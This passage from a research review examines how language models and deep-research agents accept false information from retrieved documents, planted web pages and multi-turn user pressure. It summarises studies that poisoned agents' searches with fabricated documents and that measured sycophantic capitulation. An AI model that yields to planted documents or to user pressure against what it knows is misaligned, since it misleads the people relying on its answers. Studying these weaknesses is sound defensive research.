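Wu and colleagues published a few questions in detail, which are more informative about thresholds than the averages are. One asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for agitation or aggression in adults with psychiatric disorders. The reference answer was 30 mg, so GPT-4o's stored answer of 20 mg was wrong.

| Dose in the document | Relative to the reference (30 mg) | Relative to the stored answer (20 mg) | GPT-4o's answer |
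|---|---|---|---|
| 3 mg | 0.1 times | 0.15 times | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 0.4 times | 0.6 times | 20 mg |
| 30 mg | the same | 1.5 times | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 1.5 times | 2.25 times | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 10 times | 15 times | 20 mg |

GPT-4o kept its stored answer when the document gave either of the two lowest doses or the highest, and took the document's figure for the two in between. This suggests two switching points on this question, one between 12 and 30 mg and the other between 45 and 300 mg, with the model accepting doses that fall between them.

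GPT-4o accepted a maximum dose of 45 mg but rejected 12 mg, even though 12 is closer to the stored answer of 20 mg, both as a difference and as a ratio. The range of false values it accepts is therefore not centred on the stored answer. Perhaps a lower maximum contradicts more of what the model has stored because it rules out doses the model already treats as safe, but the study doesn't test this. Five single answers also don't show how the model's probabilities changed between the doses tested.

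Other published items show different patterns. For example, GPT-4o's stored answer for the year Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of a US House committee was 1975, one year too early. It accepted 1965, ten years before its stored answer, when the document gave that date, but returned to 1975 when the document gave 1899 or 2053. When the document gave 1987, twelve years after its stored answer, it answered 1977, which matched neither the document nor its stored answer.

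In the published example, a question about the Olympic record for 10,000-metre speed skating, the model accepted every altered time except the shortest, 4.9 seconds. But the reference answer, 49.45 seconds, is probably missing its minutes, since it would require a skater to average about 200 metres per second. An altered time ten times as long, just over eight minutes, is more plausible than the reference answer, so the multiplier is a bad guide to how unbelievable the document is.

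Some of the fall in acceptance with the comical names may come from models working out the original name, rather than returning to stored knowledge. Without the document, GPT-4o said that Tatiana Poutchek partnered Whitney Jones in the doubles at a 2007 tennis tournament. When the document named "Sandy Bubbleyumya", it answered Sandy Gumulya, which was correct. Similarly, it gave one person's birthplace as Kharkiv without the document, but correctly answered Simferopol when the document said "Simpsonsopolis". Wu and colleagues mark both as cases where the model did not prefer the context, yet the document evidently changed the answer.

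A straight line fitted to averages can't show whether individual questions have sharp edges like these, because the average would decline steadily even if they did, as long as the false value left the band at a different multiplier on each question. The plots also combine upward and downward changes of the same size, which would hide a band that extends further in one direction. Wu and colleagues released their dataset and evaluations, so other researchers could look for bands question by question, but they would still need more closely spaced multipliers (the two largest are 5 and 10) and the probabilities of the competing answers.

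No one seems to have published a repeat of the full series on models from 2025 or 2026. *Task Matters* varies the plausibility of its false claims but doesn't move one answer by measured steps. *When to Trust Context* (2025) uses questions like those in ClashEval, with four levels of change labelled subtle, mild, moderate and blatant. One of its examples mixes distance from the truth with impossibility. The true answer is 2006, the year of an Iranian census. The moderate change gives 1966 and the blatant one gives 2106, which is further from the truth but also in the future, and that alone is a reason to reject it.

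The evidence for newer models covers essentially one distance from the truth. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) gave each model one fixed passage per question in support of a false answer, nearly always a fluent account of something plausible. One question asked whom Joe Biden nominated in December 2020 to lead the US health department, and the planted answer was Julian Castro. On 1,827 questions about events before the models' training data ended, GPT-5.1 gave the planted answer 42.7% of the time and o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, 33.9%. DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4.1 Mini gave it 80% to 82% of the time. These rates include questions that a model could not answer unaided, so they are not comparable with the 60.8% for GPT-4o in ClashEval. They do show that believable false answers still misled models from 2025 on a large share of questions.

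In the same study, the models' rates also depended on the instruction, even with the same questions and passages. The figures above come from a prompt that told the models to use both sources and settle any conflict with the answer they believed correct. When another prompt told them to check the passage's reliability and then either answer from it or abstain, o4-mini's rate rose to 87.0% and GPT-5.1's to 74.8%. Lai and Huang attribute the increase to the priority the second prompt gives the passage. In ClashEval, too, GPT-4 followed the document less often when asked to use its judgement than when told to adhere strictly to the document. Its acceptance also fell more steeply with rising confidence under the judgement prompt. If two studies use different instructions, a difference between their curves may therefore come from the instructions rather than from answer distance.

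### Changing a name or changing the meaning

In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026, a different team from that of *Task Matters*) compared the effects of two ways of falsifying evidence. They had GPT-4o alter genuine evidence either by replacing key entities, such as names or numbers, or by rewriting it to contradict the original meaning more broadly. They then asked seven models whether claims from three fact-checking collections were supported or refuted, first with no evidence and then with the false evidence. They excluded claims on which a model declined to give a verdict, and averaged their main results over ten runs.

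They measured resistance by the persistence rate:

PR = (claims judged correctly both without evidence and with false evidence) / (claims judged correctly without evidence)

If a model is right about 200 claims on its own and still right about 120 of them after reading the false evidence, its persistence rate is 60%. Since there are only two verdicts, the other 40% is its acceptance rate.

Every model except Llama3-8B persisted less when the evidence contradicted the meaning than when it only replaced entities. Sun, Shang and colleagues give the example of a 56% drop for Mistral-7B, but don't specify whether this means percentage points or a proportion of the original rate. The ambiguity may not matter much. Mistral-7B's overall persistence rate works out at about 62%. If the two kinds of evidence count equally towards that figure, the rate fell from about 90% with replaced entities to about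 34% with changed meaning on the first reading, or from about 86% to about 38% on the second.

A more serious problem is that Mistral-7B judged only 14.7% of the claims correctly without evidence, while guessing between two verdicts would get about half right. Its persistence rate is therefore based on a small and unusual set of claims, so the pattern across the other models is better evidence than this one high rate.

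The experiment by Sun, Shang and colleagues doesn't test whether models accept larger falsehoods more readily, so its result doesn't contradict ClashEval. The false answer is always the opposite verdict, so its distance from the truth never changes. The passages differ in how well they support that answer. After a name swap, the rest of a passage may still support the true answer, as Xie and colleagues found. The passage may also stop being about the claim. For example, a report that one company cut 500 jobs, altered to name another company, no longer gives evidence about the first. A passage that contradicts the claim's meaning avoids both problems.

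### Closeness to the question

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected web pages with opposing answers to contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one paragraph from each side and recorded which one its answer agreed with. They presented every pair in both orders, because the order can affect the answer. A paragraph's win rate is the share of its pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it.

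In four of the five models Wan and colleagues tested, all except GPT-4, the win rate rose strongly with the paragraph's similarity in meaning to the question. Readability made no difference, and perplexity made only a small one. The researchers then edited the paragraphs to test for causation. Adding "The following text is about the question:" and the question itself at the top raised the win rate substantially compared with a control edit that added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Changes that tend to impress human readers, such as adding scientific references or a more objective tone, had little effect or made the paragraph less convincing.

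Adding the heading comes close to a proper test of query similarity because it leaves the paragraph's claim unchanged. However, it is a single change rather than a series of graded ones, and the heading also labels the text as relevant, which could have an effect apart from the shared words. The experiment also doesn't involve a knowledge conflict in the usual sense. The questions were controversial, and the models were told to use only the supplied text, so their stored knowledge was not supposed to play a part.

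*Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) reports a similar preference on ordinary factual questions. The researchers paired a passage retrieved from Wikipedia with one written by a language model, choosing cases where only one led to the right answer. When that was the retrieved passage, GPT-4 answered only about 18% of questions from Natural Questions correctly, although it had answered all of them correctly from that passage alone. The generated passages resembled the questions more closely. On one set, their average Jaccard similarity to the question was 0.37, against 0.18 for the retrieved passages. When the researchers divided the questions into five equal groups by the size of this gap, the models generally favoured the generated passage more where the gap was larger.

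Generated passages also had the advantage of being complete, while retrieval systems often cut articles into fixed-length pieces that can be incomplete. The researchers compared complete generated passages with truncated ones of nearly the same length and similarity to the question. On Natural Questions, when GPT-3.5 followed one of the two sources, it followed the generated passage about 88% of the time if that passage was complete and about 74% if it was cut short at the end of a sentence. So completeness affects the choice even when similarity is roughly constant. Stored knowledge had little influence, since the models tested gave the stored answer less than 3% of the time in a subset where it and the two passages all disagreed.

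In *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026) measured similarity and fluency separately. They scored each property by the probability that a randomly chosen passage the model follows has a higher value than a randomly chosen passage it doesn't follow, so 0.5 means no relationship. In two of their three datasets, the passages were deliberately false. As four small open models learned to imitate example answers, an early stage of instruction training, they increasingly followed passages that shared words with the question, had low perplexity and were short.

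The next stage of training, in which a model learns to prefer some answers to others, undid the preference for passages similar to the query in a Llama model with 1 billion weights and strengthened it in one with 8 billion. Wangsajaya and colleagues attribute this difference to the training examples, which had a wider gap in similarity between preferred and rejected texts for the larger model. If they are right, sensitivity to query similarity depends on the training examples, and a curve measured on one model may not apply to another. However, the evidence is correlational and the models are small.

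The effect of a false passage's style can be hard to separate from the effect of its similarity to the question. *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (2025) analysed 12,000 false passages in different styles and found that objective and formal ones were closer in meaning to their questions than narrative and subjective ones. A model that prefers formal misinformation may therefore be responding to its tone or to its similarity to the question.

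The effects may also be weaker outside artificial tests. Hagström and colleagues assembled 5,490 pairs of real claims and evidence, most of it retrieved from the web. About half of the retrieved texts took no clear position or lacked enough information to settle the claim. Properties such as similarity, length and perplexity each correlated at most weakly with whether models used the evidence, and properties of the source mattered more. In CounterFact, by contrast, the evidence often repeats the claim word for word, so its similarity scores are unusually high.

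No published experiment appears to vary query similarity in steps while keeping the false answer and the stored answer fixed. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* describes an attempt to control similarity directly, but it was hard to get language models to write passages that answer a question without resembling it. The two sentences about Néma suggest why. "French kings have governed from Néma since 1850" has no words in common with the question, but the reader has to infer that kings govern from the capital, so lowering the similarity also made the support less direct. A good test would need several wordings of the same claim and a check that readers infer the false answer equally easily from each.

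A test of this would also need a carefully chosen control, because text can affect a model's answer without resembling the question. In *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026), five models judged statements about wind energy after reading passages on other subjects. The passages did not contain the false claims or any evidence about them, but acceptance of those claims rose in all five models, by about 4 to 27 percentage points depending on the claim. The same passages raised acceptance of false statements by 14 points more than that of true ones, so the models were not simply becoming more agreeable. An experimenter should therefore measure a passage's effect on the answer before using it as a control, even if its subject is unrelated.

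## How many false documents or turns does it take?

An experimenter can supply more passages that make the same false claim instead of changing the claim itself. Most experiments of this kind count whole documents or conversation turns and look for the number at which the model gives the false answer.

### From no false documents to five

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, ran this test on deep-research agents, programs in which a language model plans an investigation, makes many web searches and writes a long report. They used two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three language models. For each of 100 research tasks, they prepared a specific false conclusion and a set of documents supporting it, and made between zero and five of these documents available to the agent's searches. A report counted as accepting the false conclusion only if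 it endorsed it, not if it merely quoted or refuted it. The table averages the six combinations of agent and model.

| False documents available | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 54.7% |
| 2 | 59.5% |
| 3 | 61.0% |
| 4 | 60.3% |
| 5 | 58.3% |

The change looks abrupt, since nearly all of it comes with the first document. The rate did not rise with every added document in any of the six combinations. Each average covers about 600 reports, which gives a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the slight fall after three documents could easily be chance.

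However, a single document can contain many false claims. In one task, the question was how to model an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain, and the false conclusion was that a chemistry program has a new keyword that solves the problem. The supporting material cited a test on 100 systems, an analysis of 45 studies and a survey of 327 research groups, all invented. The experiment can't show whether the probability of accepting the conclusion rose gradually as the model read these claims one by one.

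Weaker documents produced intermediate rates. With up to three documents available, 61.0% of reports adopted the conclusion when the documents looked like research papers, 53.0% when they looked like blog posts, 44.0% for news articles and 37.5% for short social-media posts. Attributing the papers to obscure rather than prestigious sources lowered the rate from 61.0% to 46.2%. The jump from 0% to 54.7% therefore depends on how strong Zhu and colleagues made each document. These rates are averages over many tasks, so they don't show that the probability rises smoothly on any one of them.

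The 0% rate without false documents was also to be expected, because no model would invent the same keyword, with the same figures, on its own. It doesn't show that the models had stored knowledge that contradicted the false conclusions. Some of those conclusions contradicted established evidence, but others described things that don't exist, about which a model may have no stored answer.

One false document convinced the agent on 54.7% of tasks, two on 59.5%, and three on 61.0%. If each document had an independent 54.7% chance of convincing the agent, two would have succeeded on 79% of tasks and three on 91%. The tasks must therefore differ, since one document is enough on many of them and five are not enough on many others.

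Part of the reason is that an agent may never find the false documents. With three available, the agents retrieved at least one on 72% to 98% of tasks, depending on the combination. When they did, they adopted the false conclusion 51% to 81% of the time. The model may therefore read fewer documents than are available, and the curve reflects both how often the agent finds them and how the model responds to them.

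The rate rose more gradually for Gemini Deep Research, a commercial agent from Google. It was 27% with one false document, 54% with three, and between 50% and 56% with four or five. Zhu and colleagues could not alter this agent's web search, so they supplied the documents as local files, which may explain the difference. Even so, in this system one false document had much less effect than several.

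*The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026, a different team from Wan, Wallace and Klein) compared the effect of one false item with that of several. Models rated false news claims from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). The paper reports that a single supporting item raised GPT-5's average rating by 85.4%. Without evidence, its average over three levels of difficulty was about 1.6. If the 85.4% refers to the same claims, one item raised the rating to about 3.0, compared with about 3.5 for the full set. One item would then account for about three-quarters of the total effect. Further items added progressively less.

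The spread of the ratings suggests that the effect varied greatly between claims. On the claims that were easiest to reject, the standard deviation of GPT-5's ratings rose from 0.43 without evidence to 1.29 with the full set.

### Flipped answers and probabilities

In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) recorded both the probability of an answer and whether the answer changed. The study used 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, each paired with about nine web paragraphs on average, split almost evenly between "Yes" and "No". Four models answered each question without the paragraphs and then with all of them. The share of answers that flipped ranged from 10.4% for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, to 21.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

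The average probabilities moved much less. Llama-3.1-70B flipped its answer on 12.1% of the questions, but its average probability of "Yes" rose only from 68.1% to 68.8%. The paragraphs supported both sides about equally, so shifts towards "Yes" on some questions probably cancelled out shifts towards "No" on others. Naphade also reports an average absolute shift of only 0.74 percentage points for this model. Absolute shifts shouldn't cancel out, so if the figure is right, nearly all the flipped answers must have started close to a tie. But the figure is almost identical to the change in the average, so it may really be a net shift.

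(It is also unclear how Naphade obtained the probabilities. The main text defines them by the model's token probabilities, but the appendix contains a prompt that asks the model to write down a probability for each answer.)

In a separate test on 200 questions, Naphade gave the model only paragraphs that opposed its original answer, adding them one at a time up to ten. The flip threshold is the average number of paragraphs at which the answer first changed. The test was run in two versions, one where each paragraph gave a different argument for the opposing answer and one where all of them were rewordings of a single paragraph.

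| Model | Flipped by distinct paragraphs | Flip threshold | Flipped by paraphrases | Flip threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 1.52 | 76.5% | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.7% | 1.44 | 75.6% | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 1.27 | 69.8% | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 1.34 | 73.7% | 1.95 |

Llama's average threshold of 1.27 paragraphs covers only the questions on which its answer changed, so it does not show that Llama usually changes its answer after one or two paragraphs. With distinct paragraphs, the answer never changed on 37% of questions. For the rest, an average of 1.27 requires that at least 73% changed at the first paragraph. If the 37% and the 1.27 describe the same set of questions, a single paragraph changed at least 46% of all Llama's answers. The same calculation gives at least 32% for DeepSeek-R1-8B, the lowest of the four.

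On most questions, the model either changed its answer after the first paragraph or still had not changed it after ten. This resembles the result for the research agents, where the first document had most of the effect and the rest added little. Each of Naphade's paragraphs again adds a lot of misleading text at once, averaging 384 words. A changed answer is not necessarily an error, because the questions are contested and the model's first answer may have been wrong.

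In all four models, paraphrases flipped a larger share of answers than distinct paragraphs did, by 6 to 12 percentage points, but they needed more text to do it. For Llama, distinct paragraphs flipped more answers when there were only one or two, and paraphrases overtook them as the number grew. Naphade compares the effect of the paraphrases to the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to judge a statement truer after hearing it repeatedly.

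That explanation is plausible, but the two sets of texts differed in more than repetition. The distinct paragraphs came straight from web pages, and an automated judge rated three-quarters of the study's documents as weak evidence. A language model wrote the paraphrases, which may have stated the point more clearly. Using the same model to reword the distinct paragraphs would make the comparison fairer. Exact repetition also seems to have a limit, since Hu and colleagues found that copies of one assertion eventually stopped having much effect.

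Opposing evidence made the answers more stable. When Llama began with one paragraph on each side, it changed its answer less often and needed more additional paragraphs to do so. Paraphrases still influenced it, but their effect diminished faster with each addition than that of distinct paragraphs. In some of the smaller models, paraphrases kept their advantage.

### When true passages are in the prompt too

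In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) kept the number of passages at three and varied how many were false. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The true passages came from Wikipedia, and a small language model wrote the false ones. The table shows how often a model answered wrongly with the passages after answering correctly without them.

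| False passages out of three | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| 1 | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| 3 | 56.8% | 56.3% |

Surprisingly, the models lost about two-fifths of their correct answers even with no false passages (first row). Yigit-Sert suggests that the automatically retrieved Wikipedia text contained noise or lacked the necessary facts. This loss is the baseline for measuring the effect of false passages. For GPT-4o, one, two and three false passages raised the rate of lost answers by 4, 8 and 19 percentage points from this baseline. The rate counts any wrong answer, not just the one the false passage supports, so it doesn't measure how often the models accepted the false claim.

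Yigit-Sert describes a sharp break for Llama at two false passages. The sample is too small to support this. GPT-4o had answered 74 questions correctly on its own, and its rates correspond to 28, 31, 34 and 42 errors. Llama's rates correspond to 20, 23, 28 and 27 errors out of 48 questions, so the supposed break consists of five more errors. (The text says that Llama had answered 49 questions correctly, but the rates fit 48.)

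Three published examples show that the number of false passages needed to change the model's answer can differ between questions. Asked how many neurons the human brain contains, the model answered 86 billion when all three passages were true and 97 billion when two were false. On a question about a Republican politician named Donald, it still answered Rumsfeld with two false passages but switched to Trump when all three were false. On whether Harvard University is older than Newton's laws of motion, its answer stayed correct throughout. These examples were chosen for publication, but they illustrate how the average can shift gradually when questions switch at different points.

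Replacing a true passage with a false one both adds support for the false answer and removes support for the true one. Suppose the log-odds of the false answer start at −2, each false passage adds 3, and each true passage subtracts 3. (The later discussion of theory covers whether evidence really adds up like this.) One false passage alone brings the log-odds to 1 and the probability of the false answer to 73%. Adding one true passage to the same false one lowers the probability to 12%, and adding two lowers it to under 1%.

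A single false passage can be enough to mislead a model. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, gave three small open models five passages and told them to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information. When none of the passages contained an answer, the models answered at most 3% of the questions. When one passage contained a false answer and the other four contained none, they answered 41.6%. Of those answers, 63% repeated the false one and 3% were correct, so the models gave the false answer to about 26% of all the questions.

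In Setiawan's test, the models accepted the false claim even though the false passage made up only a fifth of the context. The other four passages didn't contradict it. In Yigit-Sert's tests, a third of the context was false, but it had little effect beyond the floor because the other two passages usually supported the true answer. Similarly, GPT-4o in ClashEval followed a false document less often when four others came with it.

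One false document usually misled the deep-research agents, even though they could search the whole web. A search may find nothing to refute an invented keyword, since nobody has had reason to write about it. On such tasks, the false document is the only evidence that bears directly on the claim. The agents also don't seem to have checked the document as carefully as they could have. Zhu and colleagues kept only false documents that five search-equipped models all judged misleading, and those five included the three models that powered the agents. These three models could therefore identify each document as misleading when asked to verify it, but they often accepted its conclusion during a longer task.

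These studies also differ in their instructions, their measures and the models' stored knowledge, so a count such as "one document" cannot be carried over from one experiment to another. Setiawan told the models to answer only from the passages, while Yigit-Sert told them to choose the most reliable information if the passages disagreed. Setiawan also did not limit the questions to ones the models could answer unaided.

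### Turn by turn in a conversation

In a conversation, the misleading text arrives in stages and the model replies between them. In an early study of such exchanges, *The Earth is Flat because...*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023) chose factual questions that the models could answer correctly, then argued for a false answer over several turns, using repetition and appeals to logic, credibility and emotion. They checked the answer after each turn and found that many answers changed from correct to false. But the persuasive messages contained both claims about the world and pressure from the user, so either could have caused the changes.

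A model may change its position without receiving any new evidence. Naphade cites research from 2023 in which models began to express doubt about correct answers merely because the user did. Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) built SYCON-Bench to measure this tendency, known as sycophancy, over several turns. Its main measures are the turn at which the model first gives in to the user and the number of times it changes its position under continued pressure. Among the 17 models they tested, larger models and those trained to reason resisted pressure better, while training a model to be a helpful assistant made it more likely to give in.

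In the example of the French capital, the user makes false claims that support Néma ("The king moved his court to Néma in 1850") and also objects without supporting any city ("I'm quite sure you're wrong"). To separate the effects of the two, an experimenter needs a second conversation of the same length in which the user objects but offers no facts. If the model gives up Paris at the third turn in both conversations, the false facts had little effect. The turn at which the model changes its answer is also as coarse a measure as the number of documents, because it doesn't show whether the model's confidence was already falling.

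Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, measured the probability of each diagnosis at every turn. They split 1,050 published medical cases into single findings, about 26 per case, and revealed one per turn. After each finding, the model could wait or choose one of ten diagnoses, and its first diagnosis ended the case. To measure the probabilities without disturbing the conversation, they copied it at each turn and calculated how probable each diagnosis was as the model's next output. The "patient" only supplied findings and never argued, which removes most of the social pressure.

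For each case, three other language models had agreed on the turn at which the findings first ruled out every diagnosis but the right one. Qwen3-8B answered before that turn in 99.1% of cases, and the other eight models tested did so in 15.8% to 78.6%. When Feng and colleagues switched on a reasoning mode in seven of the models, which made the models write out their reasoning before each reply, at least 94% of the diagnoses came too early.

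The study can't show whether confidence falls before a model reverses its answer, because the models could not take back a diagnosis. But a simple statistical model could partly predict whether the next turn would bring a diagnosis, using the language model's current confidence and the amount of evidence so far. It scored 0.835, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the language model's current tendency to answer and the change in its confidence since the previous turn raised that score to 0.854, and raised the score for detecting a wrong diagnosis from 0.845 to 0.879. These gains are small, but they suggest that at least some apparently sudden answers follow a measurable change in the probabilities.

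### Does a false belief outlast the correction?

Feng and colleagues also planted misleading findings in 318 of the cases. In one case, the patient had a fungus ball in the middle ear, and the added finding was a pressure test that suggested fluid behind the eardrum. For each case, they wrote a weak and a strong finding in favour of the same wrong diagnosis and compared the effects of inserting each at the same point. Three language models checked that the original findings still determined the right diagnosis at the same place in the sequence as before, so a perfect reasoner would have rejected the wrong one by the end.

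When Feng and colleagues inserted the finding early, the strong version raised the probability of the wrong diagnosis by 11.1 to 24.6 percentage points more than the weak version, depending on the model. After the models had received all the original findings, the probability was still 4.4 to 12.5 points higher with the strong version, and 30% to 61% of the initial difference remained. The strong version also lowered the share of cases that the models diagnosed correctly, by 1.0 point for Qwen3-8B and by up to 26.7 points for Qwen3.6-27B.

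The fall in accuracy does not directly measure this persistence. The probabilities come from conversations that continued to the last finding, while the accuracy figures come from ordinary runs, which ended as soon as the model gave a diagnosis. For Qwen3.6-27B, which lost the most accuracy, the difference in probability had shrunk from 24.6 points to 8.6 by the last finding, so many of its errors probably occurred because it answered before the later findings could correct it. In a related test of five models, the share of cases in which a model chose the planted diagnosis before the corrective evidence arrived ranged from 27.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 66.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

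When Feng and colleagues prevented models from giving a diagnosis until the evidence was sufficient, accuracy rose by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points among cases that a model had originally answered too early. These cases contained no planted findings, but they show that later evidence can correct a mistaken first impression if the model hasn't yet given a diagnosis.

The lasting difference in probability does not amount to hysteresis either, because the researchers never withdrew the misleading finding. The two prompts being compared still contained different text at the end, so even a system with no memory of the path would be expected to show some difference.

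Suppose the strong finding raises the probability of the wrong diagnosis from 30% to 50%, which is 20 percentage points, or 0.85 in log-odds. Later findings reduce the probability to 10% in the version without the strong finding. If the strong finding still adds 0.85 to the log-odds, the probability in the other version is 21%, a difference of 11 points. About half of the initial effect in percentage points remains, much as in the experiment, even though the model has weighed each finding the same way throughout. Such a model would be wrong to give the finding so much weight once the other evidence had ruled out the diagnosis, but the error would not depend on the order of events.

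Another experiment in the study comes closer to testing path dependence. Feng and colleagues shuffled the findings that came before the sufficient one and compared the outcomes. In 29.0% to 52.9% of cases, models gave different final diagnoses in the two orders or gave a diagnosis in only one. Many of these cases again came from models that answered early, when they had seen different findings in the two orders.

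When a model reached the same full set of evidence in both orders, its probabilities for the ten diagnoses were very similar. The models' average differences were between 0.009 and 0.044 on a measure that runs from 0 to about 0.69. Yet for eight of the nine models, the final outcome differed in 6% to 21% of these cases. The ninth, Qwen3-8B, reached the full set in both orders in only seven cases. A small difference in probability can change a close decision, so the order affected the final outcomes more than the probabilities.

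Some of this is general instability. Reassigning the letters A to J among the ten diagnoses, with the findings unchanged, altered the final outcome in 9.7% to 28.8% of cases. Repeating an earlier finding instead of adding an irrelevant sentence about the weather changed the next reply in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons. To establish hysteresis, a study would have to show an effect beyond changes like these.

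Other experiments don't consistently show that early falsehoods have more influence than later ones. In Naphade's balanced tests, Llama was 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer when the supporting paragraph came first. The research agents showed a much larger effect in the opposite direction. When Zhu and colleagues introduced up to three false documents with the first search, 40.5% of reports adopted the false conclusion, compared with 85.5% when the documents arrived after the last search, just before the agent wrote its report. Early documents may lose influence because later research contradicts them, or because the agent drops them from its notes and no longer has them when it writes the report.

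To test for hysteresis in the medical cases, the experimenter would have to retract the false finding. Once the model favoured the wrong diagnosis, fluid behind the eardrum, the experimenter could add a turn explaining that the pressure test belonged to another patient. If the probability of that diagnosis stayed higher than in a conversation where the mistaken test and its retraction arrived together, the earlier shift itself would have had a lasting effect.

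## Does stronger stored knowledge delay the shift?

A model should need more misleading text to switch to a false answer when its stored knowledge of the true answer is stronger. In the formula a + bx, a is the log-odds of the false answer before any misleading text, so stronger knowledge means a lower a. In the earlier worked example, lowering a from −4 to −6 moves the switching point from a dose of 4 to 6 but leaves the transition width at 4.4, so stronger knowledge could delay the shift without making it more abrupt. Few experiments measure this delay directly. Most give the model one fixed dose of false text and compare how often it switches to the false answer for strongly and weakly stored facts.

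### Measuring how well a model knows a fact

The most direct measure is the probability of the stored answer when there is no context, which Wu and colleagues used in ClashEval. An experimenter who can see only the answers can reword the question several times and check whether the answer stays the same. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, used seven rewordings and put matching answers into groups. If group i contains N_i of the n answers, their memory strength score is:

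S = Σ (N_i / n) log(N_i / n)

The score is 0 if all seven answers agree, about −0.41 if one differs from the other six, and about −1.95 if all seven differ. No value between −0.41 and 0 is possible, so the score can't distinguish a fact the model knows fairly well from one it knows perfectly if both produce seven matching answers. A model can also score 0 by giving the same wrong answer seven times.

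Popularity is a cruder substitute for measuring stored knowledge. PopQA records monthly Wikipedia page views for each question's subject, and researchers assume that popular subjects appeared more often in the training text. Researchers can use this measure without access to the model, but it gives every model the same score for a fact, regardless of what that model learned.

### One false sentence against 450 facts

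In a single-author preprint based on 9,970 calls to five models, Jeripity Venkata divided 450 PopQA questions into three equal groups by popularity. Monthly page views ranged from 27 to 373 in the lowest group and from 2,893 to 492,490 in the highest. The false answer was a random name of the right type. For an obscure film by Gus Trikonis, for example, the false sentence named David Nutter as the director.

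Each model received the false sentence both alone and in a conversation where it had already answered the question. There, the user replied that a new source disagreed, gave the false sentence and asked again. The table shows how often the models followed the sentence. The last three columns refer to the conversation, and the coefficient is the change in log-odds per unit of log popularity.

| Model | Sentence alone | After its own answer | Least popular third | Most popular third | Coefficient |
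|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | −0.391 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 94.6% | 71.0% | −0.376 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 94.5% | −0.503 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 84.6% | 53.8% | −0.445 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 64.4% | 43.4% | −0.383 |

(In its discussion of safety, the preprint gives 94.6% as GPT-5.5's rate for famous facts. Its own results show that this is the rate for obscure ones.)

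Popularity lowered acceptance in all five models, but the evidence for Gemini is weak. Its acceptance rate barely changed between the groups, and the 95% confidence interval for its coefficient runs from −0.90 to −0.10. Jeripity Venkata calls that result suggestive.

With the sentence alone, popularity made little difference except in Llama, whose rate fell from 94.7% in the least popular group to 72.0% in the most popular. Jeripity Venkata concludes that a lone document and a document that competes with the model's own answer are separate regimes, and that the strength of stored knowledge matters mainly in the second. A simpler explanation is that the lone sentence pushes the rates so close to 100% that they have no room to vary. In the conversation, Claude's log-odds of following the sentence are about 3.0 for the least popular subjects and 0.9 for the most popular. Adding 3.4 to both gives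 rates of 99.8% and 98.7%. The observed rates with the sentence alone were 100% and 98.7%, so popularity may have the same effect in both situations.

Another problem is that the models got many of the questions wrong even without context, with accuracy ranging from 39.6% for DeepSeek to 62.0% for GPT-5.5. On obscure subjects, a model's "own answer" was often a wrong guess, so switching to another wrong answer was not a loss of knowledge. The popularity effect therefore partly reflects whether the models knew the facts at all, which the regressions don't control for. This doesn't undermine the near-100% rates for the lone sentence. Claude answered 52.0% of the questions correctly without context and failed to follow the false sentence on only 0.9% of all questions, so it must have given up at least 98% of the answers it knew.

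Some of the false answers were also absurd. One sentence named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American senator Rand Paul. When Jeripity Venkata removed the 60 questions on which Llama had resisted the lone sentence, the effect of popularity on Llama shrank but remained significant.

### When the model has already answered

Having the model answer first changed the results by more than ten percentage points in four of the five models. Quoting the earlier answer in the user's message ("You said ...") before the false sentence had much less effect in the commercial models. Claude still followed the false sentence 94.2% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.2%. Jeripity Venkata infers that the answer has to appear as the model's own reply to have the larger effect. But only the full conversation included the words "New source disagrees", which draw attention to the conflict. He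 did not test those words without an earlier reply, so they may account for part of the difference.

Other research supports the idea that seeing an earlier answer makes a model less likely to change it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), models that received advice changed their minds 17.2% of the time when they could see their first answer and 33.2% when it was hidden. The first answer was the same in both conditions, so the difference came from the text in the prompt and not from stored knowledge.

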